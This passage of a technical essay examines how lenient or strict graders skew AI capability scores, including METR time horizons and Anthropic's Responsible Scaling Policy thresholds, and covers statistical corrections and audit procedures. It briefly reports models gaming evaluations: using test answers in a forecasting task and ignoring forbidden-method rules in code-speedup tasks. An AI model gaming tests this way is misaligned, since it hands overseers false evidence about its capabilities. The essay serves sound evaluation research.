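If a grader passes 20% of failed attempts, a model with a true 50% horizon of 6 hours has a measured one of about 12 hours, and its measured 80% horizon is 75 minutes instead of 50. If the grader passes half or more of failed attempts, the observed success rate stays above 50% however long the tasks are, so the measured 50% horizon has no finite value.

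The slope differs between models. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a slope near 0.6. At that slope, an f of 20% would make the 50% horizon 2.3 times too long and the 80% horizon 1.6 times too long. At a steeper slope of 1, they would be 1.7 and 1.3 times too long.

METR would not get exactly these numbers, because it fits a curve that falls towards zero for very long tasks. If the observed success rate levels off at f instead, the best-fitting curve becomes too shallow, and the resulting horizon depends on which task lengths the suite contains. METR has tried several other curves, including one with a ceiling slightly below 100% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, but none has a corresponding floor above zero to allow for wrong passes. The false-positive rate may also vary with task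 length, for instance if long tasks have more thorough tests or if models exploit the grader more often on hard tasks.

Other choices in METR's analysis also have large effects. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out the public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%. Correcting for an f of 20% would lower the 50% horizon by about 52%. METR computes its confidence intervals, which often span a factor of two in each direction, by resampling tasks and attempts. Resampling treats each verdict as correct, so the intervals don't account for a grader that is lenient across the whole suite.

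False negatives can also make a horizon too long. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon almost doubled. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. If some of those failures were correct answers that the grader rejected, the published 50% horizon would be too long and the 80% horizon too short.

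### Anthropic's threshold for the hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. One checkpoint is the ability to carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. To test for this ability, Anthropic took the tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would take an engineer more than an hour, ran each model ten times and averaged the results. The threshold is a pass rate above 50%.

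Anthropic used 42 tasks for the Claude 4 and 4.1 models and 45 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, so the threshold rose from 21 tasks to 22.5. The scores come from Anthropic's system cards for the Claude 4 models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 (*System Card*, 2026). The last two columns below show what the true success rate would be with the example grader and with a strict grader that has the example's false-positive and false-negative rates swapped.

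| Model | Tasks passed, average | Score | True rate if f = 20%, m = 5% | True rate if f = 5%, m = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 of 42 | 36.7% | 22% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 16.6 of 42 | 39.5% | 26% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.4 of 42 | 43.8% | 32% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.4 of 45 | 45.3% | 34% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 of 45 | 46.7% | 36% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.7 of 45 | 48.2% | 38% | 58% |

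All six models scored below the threshold. If the grader was lenient, their true scores were even lower, but if it was strict, four of the six had already passed the threshold.

At a threshold of exactly 50%, only the difference between the two error rates matters, because a model that really solves half the tasks has an expected score of 50% + (f − m)/2. Sonnet 4.6 would therefore have had a true success rate above 50% if m exceeded f by more than 3.6 percentage points. It missed the threshold by 0.8 tasks, so a single task that it always solved, with a test that always rejected its solution, would be enough to explain the shortfall.

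Anthropic gives no estimate of f or m in its descriptions of this evaluation in the four cards. The direction of the error is hard to guess from other evidence. The benchmark's tests accept many wrong patches. But among the tasks that o3 often failed, OpenAI's audit found many tests that reject correct work, and the hard subset probably overlaps heavily with those tasks.

Which error is worse depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations, which show that a model is below a capability level, from rule-in evaluations, which show that a model has reached it. Most of its evaluations are rule-out. If a lenient grader pushes a weak model over a rule-out threshold, the evaluation stops being useful and Anthropic has to look at other evidence, which takes time. If a strict grader keeps a capable model below the threshold, the company may wrongly conclude that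 the model lacks the capability. False negatives are therefore more dangerous on the hard subset.

The score was not decisive in practice. When Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, which scored 45.3%, it wrote that its models were arguably already at the checkpoint and that it had put the corresponding security measures in place. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer also consider all the evidence before making final decisions about capability levels.

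Newer models have since passed the threshold by a wide margin. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists results by difficulty for 42 tasks that take one to four hours and three that take longer. As of September 2026, Claude Opus 5 passed 90% of the 42 and all three longer tasks, or about 41 of 45 (91%). Its true success rate would be below 50% only if the tests accepted more than 82% of wrong patches, assuming they rejected no correct ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed all 45 tasks. If many of the tests reject some correct patches, a perfect score suggests the model had seen some of the published solutions.

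Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says that the model had saturated most of the automated evaluations of AI research ability, and that its conclusion rested mainly on a staff survey. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that the autonomy evaluations are now fully saturated and that Anthropic relies on impressions instead. Impressions also contain errors, which are harder to measure than those of a test suite.

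### Thresholds for the best of many trials

For many of its other evaluations, Anthropic runs a task 30 times and reports the best result instead of the average. It used a Claude model to check the Opus 4.6 evaluations and found several problems, including grading failures. Anthropic judged that these didn't affect the overall picture, partly because it had run 30 trials, checked for failures and usually reported the best result.

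Reporting the maximum score from 30 trials protects against false negatives, because one accepted success is enough. It also makes false positives more damaging, as does retrying until an answer passes. If each trial independently has a 5% chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, the chance that at least one of the 30 does so is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

In a forecasting task from the Sonnet 4.6 evaluations, two trials appeared to beat the threshold. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that in both trials the model had used the test answers during training or while choosing its settings. The company threw out both results and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Without that check, the highest score would have come from one of the two invalid trials.

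The Opus 4.5 card describes a similar problem with tasks that ask a model to speed up code. Two versions of the task forbid certain methods, but the grader did not reject solutions that used them. The agent program also repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more, which often led it to break the rules. Anthropic concluded that the high scores came partly from real skill and partly from ignoring instructions, and stopped treating those two versions as reliable.

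### Lenient grading and under-elicitation

Evaluators sometimes under-elicit a model, meaning they fail to bring out all that it can do, for example because they use unsuitable prompts or a poor agent program. This makes scores too low, while lenient grading usually makes them too high, so an evaluator might hope that the two errors roughly cancel.

They cancel only at one level of ability. Suppose that a model could solve a share A of the tasks under ideal conditions, but solves 10 points less in the evaluation. With the example grader, the results are:

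| Ability under ideal conditions | True success rate in the test | Published score | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 27.5% | +7.5 |
| 50% | 40% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | 72.5% | −7.5 |

The score is too high for the weak model and too low for the strong one. In general, if the elicitation shortfall is d, the two errors cancel at A = d + (f − d)/(f + m). When d is larger than f, lenient grading can't make up for the shortfall, so the score is always too low.

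A fixed shortfall is a simplification. If poor elicitation instead reduced every model's successes by a fifth, the net errors at the same three levels of ability would be +12, 0 and −12 points.

Real shortfalls also differ from model to model. Vals AI used a simple agent program that gives the model only a command line. Its percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 13 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with Anthropic's average of 20.4. The figures were 17 and 21 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 22 and 21.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap ranged from 16 percentage points to about zero, although the tasks and tests came from the same benchmark. Chance and different model settings probably explain part of this variation, but no fixed amount of leniency could have corrected all three scores.

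In the Claude 4 evaluations, Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365 on a set of internal research tasks, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating the reason, but noted that it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for the older model. That tuning may have reversed the expected order of the models.

Even when false positives and false negatives cancel in the average score, they usually fall on different tasks, so the list of tasks marked as solved can still include unsolved tasks and omit solved ones. This matters if a dangerous capability depends on a few specific tasks.

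### Errors that differ between tasks

The formula uses one value of f and one of m, but some test suites are much worse than others. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks, that 20 of them have tests that accept anything, and that the tests for the other 80 are perfect. A model solves 40 of the 100 tasks. Its score depends on which ones:

| Where the 20 faulty tests are | False positives | Published score | f for this model |
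|---|---|---|---|
| All on tasks the model solves | 0 | 40% | 0% |
| Spread evenly over all tasks | 12 | 52% | 20% |
| All on tasks the model fails | 20 | 60% | 33% |

The test suites are equally lenient on average in all three rows, but the model crosses a 50% threshold in only two. To predict the error in a score, an evaluator needs to know how lenient the tests are on the tasks the model fails.

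An estimate of f for a whole benchmark may be wrong for a subset such as Anthropic's 45 hard tasks, because each task there contributes 2.2 points and a few unusual test suites can outweigh the rest.

### Errors that differ between models

Inflation is largest for the weakest models only if f is the same for every model. The SWE-ABS results for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, which lost about 28% and 22% of their passes, suggest that it isn't. If the stricter tests are right and the original tests rejected nothing correct, the figures are:

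| Model | Original score | True success rate | Inflation | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 16.7% | 6.5 points | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 58.0% | 16.4 points | 39% |

Here the stronger model gains more from lenient grading, although it makes only half as many incorrect attempts. This agrees with Iyengar's finding that tests accept a larger share of a strong model's mistakes. Stricter tests would exaggerate the difference if they rejected some correct patches, because the stronger model has more of them. However, even if a quarter of each model's rejections were mistaken, f would be about 6% for GPT-4o and 32% for Opus 4.5.

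An evaluator who measures f on an old, weak model and applies it to a new one may therefore greatly underestimate the inflation in the new model's score. The threshold formula should use the value of f for models whose true success rate is near the threshold.

Model judges can also be much better at grading one model than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, with Mistral Large among the judges grading Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper compares judges by Youden's J, which equals 1 − f − m. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often has a J of 0.

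On mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points, but their scores from the raw verdicts differed by 4.6 points in the opposite direction.

The biology questions produced a larger gap, with a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The published score rises by J points for each point of real improvement, so a 10-point gain in accuracy would add about 4 points to Qwen's score but less than 1 to Gemma's. Gemma's expected score would be only 9 points higher if it got every answer right than if it got every answer wrong. If the threshold lay outside that 9-point range, the expected score would be on the same side of it whatever Gemma's true accuracy was.

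## Measuring a grader's errors and correcting the score

An evaluator who knows f and m can calculate the true success rate from a published score. Measuring f and m requires an audit, which is a more careful review of a sample of graded attempts. The way the evaluator chooses that sample determines what the audit can measure.

### Which attempts to audit

Take the example grader again, with f = 20% and m = 5%, and a model that scores 50% on 100 attempts. A flawless audit of all 100 would find:

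| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 48 | 60 |

Many audits cover only accepted attempts, since every false positive is among them. Here such an audit would find that 12 of the 50 passes, or 24%, are wrong. It wouldn't be enough to calculate f or m, because both also depend on how many rejected attempts were correct. If all 50 rejected attempts were incorrect, f would be 12 out of 62 (19%) and the true success rate would be 38%. If half of them were correct, f would be 12 out of 37 (32%), m would be 25 out of 63 (40%), and the true success rate would be 63%.

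The simplest sound design is a random sample of all attempts, both accepted and rejected. An evaluator can also sample the two groups separately, which helps when one of them is small, but then has to weight the results. Suppose a model scores 80% with the same grader, and the evaluator reviews 100 accepted and 100 rejected attempts. On average, 5 of the accepted and 80 of the rejected attempts will be incorrect. Accepted attempts are four times as common as rejected ones in the full results, so the 5 must count as 20, and f is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Without the weighting, f would come out as 5 out of 85, or about 6%.

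Auditing the most suspicious cases finds more errors per hour but gives a biased estimate of the grader's accuracy. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) audited an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. For one type of prompt, a reference model confirmed 67% of the flags in a sample weighted towards difficult responses and 96% in a balanced sample, although the second figure is based on only 24 flags.

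### The corrected score

Solving the earlier formula for the pass rate, p = f + (1 − f − m)θ, for θ gives the corrected score:

θ = (p − f)/(1 − f − m).

With p = 50%, f = 20% and m = 5%, the corrected score is 30/75, or 40%. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

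The formula can produce impossible rates when the audit is small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) describes an audit that estimated the judge's specificity from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The correction also fails when a judge reports no faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for faults in conversations with a transaction agent and flagged none in one batch. The corrected fault rate is then zero or negative, however many faults the judge missed. The same study warns against combining rates with different units, such as an error rate per type of fault and a score per conversational turn. For the same reason, the share of tasks with weak tests can't be used as f.

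### The cost in certainty

Suppose the grader accepted 10 of the 50 incorrect answers used to estimate f. The estimate's standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/50), or 5.7 percentage points. When f rises by one point, the corrected score falls by (1 − θ)/(1 − f − m) points, which is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8 here. The error in f alone therefore gives the corrected score a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × 5.7 × 0.8, or about ±9 points.

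The other two inputs are uncertain as well. If p comes from 500 attempts and m from 50 audited correct answers, the contributions are:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the corrected score |
|---|---|
| f, from 50 incorrect answers | ±8.9 points |
| p, from 500 attempts | ±5.8 points |
| m, from 50 correct answers | ±3.2 points |
| All three combined | ±11.1 points |

The corrected score is 40%, with an interval from 29% to 51%. This interval is about two and a half times as wide as the usual one around the raw score.

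Lee and colleagues build their confidence intervals from these three sources, with minor adjustments for small samples. They tested the method in simulations with f = 30%, m = 10%, 1,000 graded answers and 200 audited ones. The ordinary interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few levels of ability where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every level.

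They also work out how best to divide a fixed number of audits between incorrect and correct answers. When both error rates are small, the best ratio of incorrect to correct answers is roughly (1/p − 1) × √(f/m). For the example grader at a score of 50%, this means auditing twice as many incorrect answers as correct ones. With 100 audited answers, that division reduces the margin from 11.1 to 10.4 points. An evaluator usually can't choose answers this way, because nobody knows which ones are incorrect until someone has reviewed them.

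Correcting a score for the judge's errors can leave the estimate imprecise. Lee and colleagues tested the correction on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, used a tenth of the human votes as the audit sample, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an average of the same number of human votes. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to do so on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

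### Moving the threshold instead of the score

An evaluator who only needs a decision can leave the score alone and move the threshold. A model whose true success rate is exactly T has an expected score of

T′ = f + (1 − f − m)T.

For the example grader and a threshold T of 50%, T′ is 57.5%. Comparing the raw score with T′ is algebraically the same as comparing the corrected score with T. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety margin that limits the chance of certifying a model that doesn't meet the standard.

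The method was written for failure rates, but it works equally well for showing that a model lacks a capability. The evaluator chooses an acceptable risk of wrongly ruling the capability out, say 5%, and lowers T′ by 1.645 standard errors to get a cut-off. The standard error includes the uncertainty in f and m, so a smaller audit lowers the cut-off further. With the sample sizes used above, the margin is 6.4 points, so a score below 51.1% rules the capability out. By the same reasoning, a score above 63.9% would show that the model has it. Scores in between are inconclusive. The model that scored 50% falls just below the lower cut-off, so the evaluator can rule the capability out, even though the raw score had reached the original threshold.

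If the evaluator knew f and m exactly, the margin would shrink to 3.6 points and the lower cut-off would rise to 53.9%. Feng and colleagues call the power lost by not knowing these error rates the "oracle gap". In their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, every practical method fell well short of a test with known error rates. Their method kept the rate of wrong certifications near the chosen 5% and beat a test based only on human labels when the judge was good. The guarantee is approximate because its error term disappears only as the samples grow, and it may fail for very small audits.

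### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without using f and m. The evaluator grades a large sample automatically, audits a small random sample, and measures how far the grader's pass rate exceeds the true success rate in the audit. In an audit of 100 attempts with the results in the first table, the grader accepts 12 incorrect attempts and rejects 2 correct ones, so its pass rate is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from the automatic score of 50% gives 40%.

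A refinement called PPI++ starts from the audited success rate and adjusts it for luck in the draw:

corrected score = audited success rate + λ × (pass rate in the large sample − pass rate in the audit).

Suppose that 43% of the audited attempts are correct, and that the grader accepted 55% of them but only 50% of the large sample, so the audit probably drew slightly too many good attempts. With λ = 0.6, the corrected score is 43 + 0.6 × (50 − 55), or 40%. The evaluator chooses λ to make the corrected score as precise as possible. If the grader is useless, the best λ is close to zero and the corrected score stays close to the audit's 43%.

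Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples when the audit is random. They also show that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the theoretical limit for yes-or-no verdicts. Their variance formulas give these 95% margins for the example grader and 100 audited attempts:

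| Method | With 500 other attempts | With unlimited other attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | ±9.6 points | ±9.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.6 points | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8.3 points | ±7.1 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.1 points | ±6.5 points |

With 500 attempts, the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise than the audit alone. The choice of method can also change the conclusion. If the threshold is 50%, the Rogan–Gladen interval of 29% to 51% is too wide to show which side of it the score is on. The PPI++ interval, which takes the same human labour, runs from 33% to 47% and so places the score below the threshold.

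Unlike the Rogan–Gladen estimator, prediction-powered inference assumes that the audited attempts contain the same proportion of correct answers as the rest. If the evaluator had audited an older set of answers, of which 70% were correct, the pass rate there would have been only 2.5 points too high. Subtracting 2.5 points from the 50% pass rate would give 47.5%, when the true figure is 40%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 40%, provided that f and m were the same in both sets. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

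### Limits on the error rates

A small audit can give implausible error rates by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts f and m each to a 75% credible interval calculated from the audit. If the grader accepted 10 of 50 incorrect answers in the audit, f must lie between about 15% and 28%. The paper's method, constrained maximum likelihood, looks for the combination of θ, f and m that makes the observed verdicts most probable within these limits on f and m.

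The researchers tested this on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from the model Alpaca-7B. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ and similar methods, which makes the typical error only about 5% smaller. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and allows different error rates in each group lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

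If the true f lies outside the range, the estimate is biased, and automatically grading more answers doesn't reduce that bias. A 75% interval misses the true value about a quarter of the time, though usually by a small amount. The theoretical analysis also covers only fixed values of f and m, not ranges derived from the same audit that the method then reuses. For a decision near a threshold, the small gain in precision seems a weak reason to accept another source of bias.

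### Error rates from another model's answers

Auditing every new model is expensive, so evaluators would like to measure f and m once and reuse them. They can do this with the Rogan–Gladen estimator if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on which model wrote it.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge the answers of all 15 without seeing a reference answer. They compared error detection only on problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once, so differences in difficulty can't explain the result. In all three subjects, nearly all judges accepted a larger share of wrong answers from stronger models. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B had a false-positive rate of 32% when judging Llama-3.1-8B and 83%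 when judging the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to build consistent arguments on an early error.

An evaluator who reuses the lower rate will get a badly wrong result. Suppose the stronger model really solves half the problems and m is 5%. It scores 89%. Correcting this with f = 32% gives (89 − 32)/63, or about 90%. The correction leaves the score 40 points too high and makes it look as if someone had checked it. In general, if the audit gives f but the true rate for the new model is f′, the corrected score is wrong by

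(1 − θ)(f′ − f)/(1 − f − m).

These judges had no reference answers, and such judges are probably the most vulnerable. But test suites have the same problem, as Iyengar's results for HumanEval showed. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that evaluators must measure a grader's false acceptances on the tested model's own errors, rather than on deliberately corrupted answers or other models' mistakes.

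Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because a correction can raise one model's score and lower the other's. Fiedler applied several corrections to Mistral Large's verdicts on Gemma and Qwen. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| No correction | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
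| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate audits | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates made the comparison worse in both subjects. In biology it put Gemma 33 points behind when it was almost 5 points ahead, and the interval did not reveal the error. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ did best, though even its biology interval did not contain the true difference.

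Before trusting a correction, Fiedler recommends checking that J, which equals 1 − f − m, is large enough, because any mistake in the error rates grows in proportion to 1/J. Fiedler also recommends checking whether J differs between the models. If it clearly does, as in biology, the models can't share error rates. Sharing can be unsafe even without a clear difference. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction nearly doubled the error.

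A scorer's error rates can change with the prompt, even for a single model. In Crayton's balanced audit, the scorer wrongly flagged between 2.6% and 33.3% of sound responses, depending on the prompt, although its overall agreement with the reference labels was high. With 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain much of this range. Correcting one comparison between prompts for the scorer's errors gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. When the reference model labeled the same cases under both prompts, the difference was 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Direct review of matched cases therefore gave a much more precise estimate than a correction based on a small, separate audit.

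### Auditors that make mistakes

All these methods treat the auditor's verdicts as correct. If the auditor makes mistakes, the corrected score approaches the score the auditor would have produced by grading every attempt, which may differ from the true success rate.

An auditor's random mistakes distort the estimated error rates more than the corrected score. If an auditor misjudges a random 5% of the 100 attempts in the first table, the audit gives, on average, an f of 22.5% and an m of 10.5%, which is more than twice the true miss rate. The corrected score is 41%, only one point too high, because most of the auditor's mistakes cancel out.

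Mistakes that the auditor shares with the grader are more dangerous. If the auditor misses 6 of the 12 wrong passes, f appears to be 11% and the corrected score is 46% instead of 40%. A larger audit would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong score without correcting it.

Model auditors are especially prone to this, because models tend to miss the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, cites a finding that nine leading model judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. Agreement between model auditors is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Crayton's two raters, from different companies, agreed on 94 of 96 responses, but Crayton doesn't treat either rater's grades as the truth. In the comparison between prompts described above, the difference was 7.0 points using one rater's grades and 10.7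 using the other's.

Human auditors also disagree, as METR found when maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their projects had already merged. An auditor that strict would produce a high f and a low corrected score. Two independent reviewers can expose careless mistakes, but not a misunderstanding they share. For code, a test that the patch fails is better evidence than a second opinion, provided the task requires the behaviour tested.

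Some evaluators have people review only the cases where a model auditor disagrees with the grader. This saves time but can't reveal errors that the auditor and grader share. People also need to check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

### A procedure for a score near the threshold

For a small benchmark, correcting the score statistically makes little sense. Someone can review every attempt on 45 tasks by hand, and with so few tasks any estimate of f would be very uncertain. For a larger benchmark, an evaluator could proceed as follows:

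1. **Fix the rules before looking at the results.** Write down the threshold, the standard of correctness, the more dangerous kind of wrong conclusion and the maximum size of the audit. Extending an audit until the interval happens to clear the threshold makes a wrong conclusion more likely.
2. **Finish the grader first.** Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that adjusting a judge on the audited answers makes its errors look rarer than they are. The same applies to repairing weak tests that the audit exposes. After any such change, the evaluator needs a fresh audit sample.
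3. **Draw the audit at random from the tested model's own attempts.** Include accepted and rejected attempts, and take at most one per task, because a faulty test tends to make the same mistake repeatedly. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model compared. Near a threshold that is too few. For the example grader with 500 other attempts, 30 audited attempts leave a PPI++ margin of ±12 points, and reducing it to ±5 takes roughly 230.
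4. **Hide the grader's verdict from the reviewers.** Have two people judge each attempt separately and settle their disagreements by a rule chosen in advance. If the task doesn't specify the disputed behaviour, mark the attempt as undecided, and calculate the result once with all such attempts correct and once with all of them incorrect.
5. **Correct the score even if the grader seems reliable.** In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced spurious differences about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Perfect agreement in a small audit isn't proof either. If a grader rejects all of 30 incorrect answers, its true f could still be almost 10%. With a random audit of the model's own answers, PPI++ is the best default.
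6. **Compare the whole interval with the threshold.** If it lies entirely on one side under both treatments of the undecided attempts, the evaluator has an answer. If not, the result is inconclusive. When missing a dangerous capability would be the worse mistake, the evaluator should then assume that the model may have it and look for other evidence.
7. **Publish enough for others to repeat the calculation.** This means the raw and corrected scores, the interval, the four audit counts, the sampling method, the exact version of the grader and the way reviewers settled disagreements.
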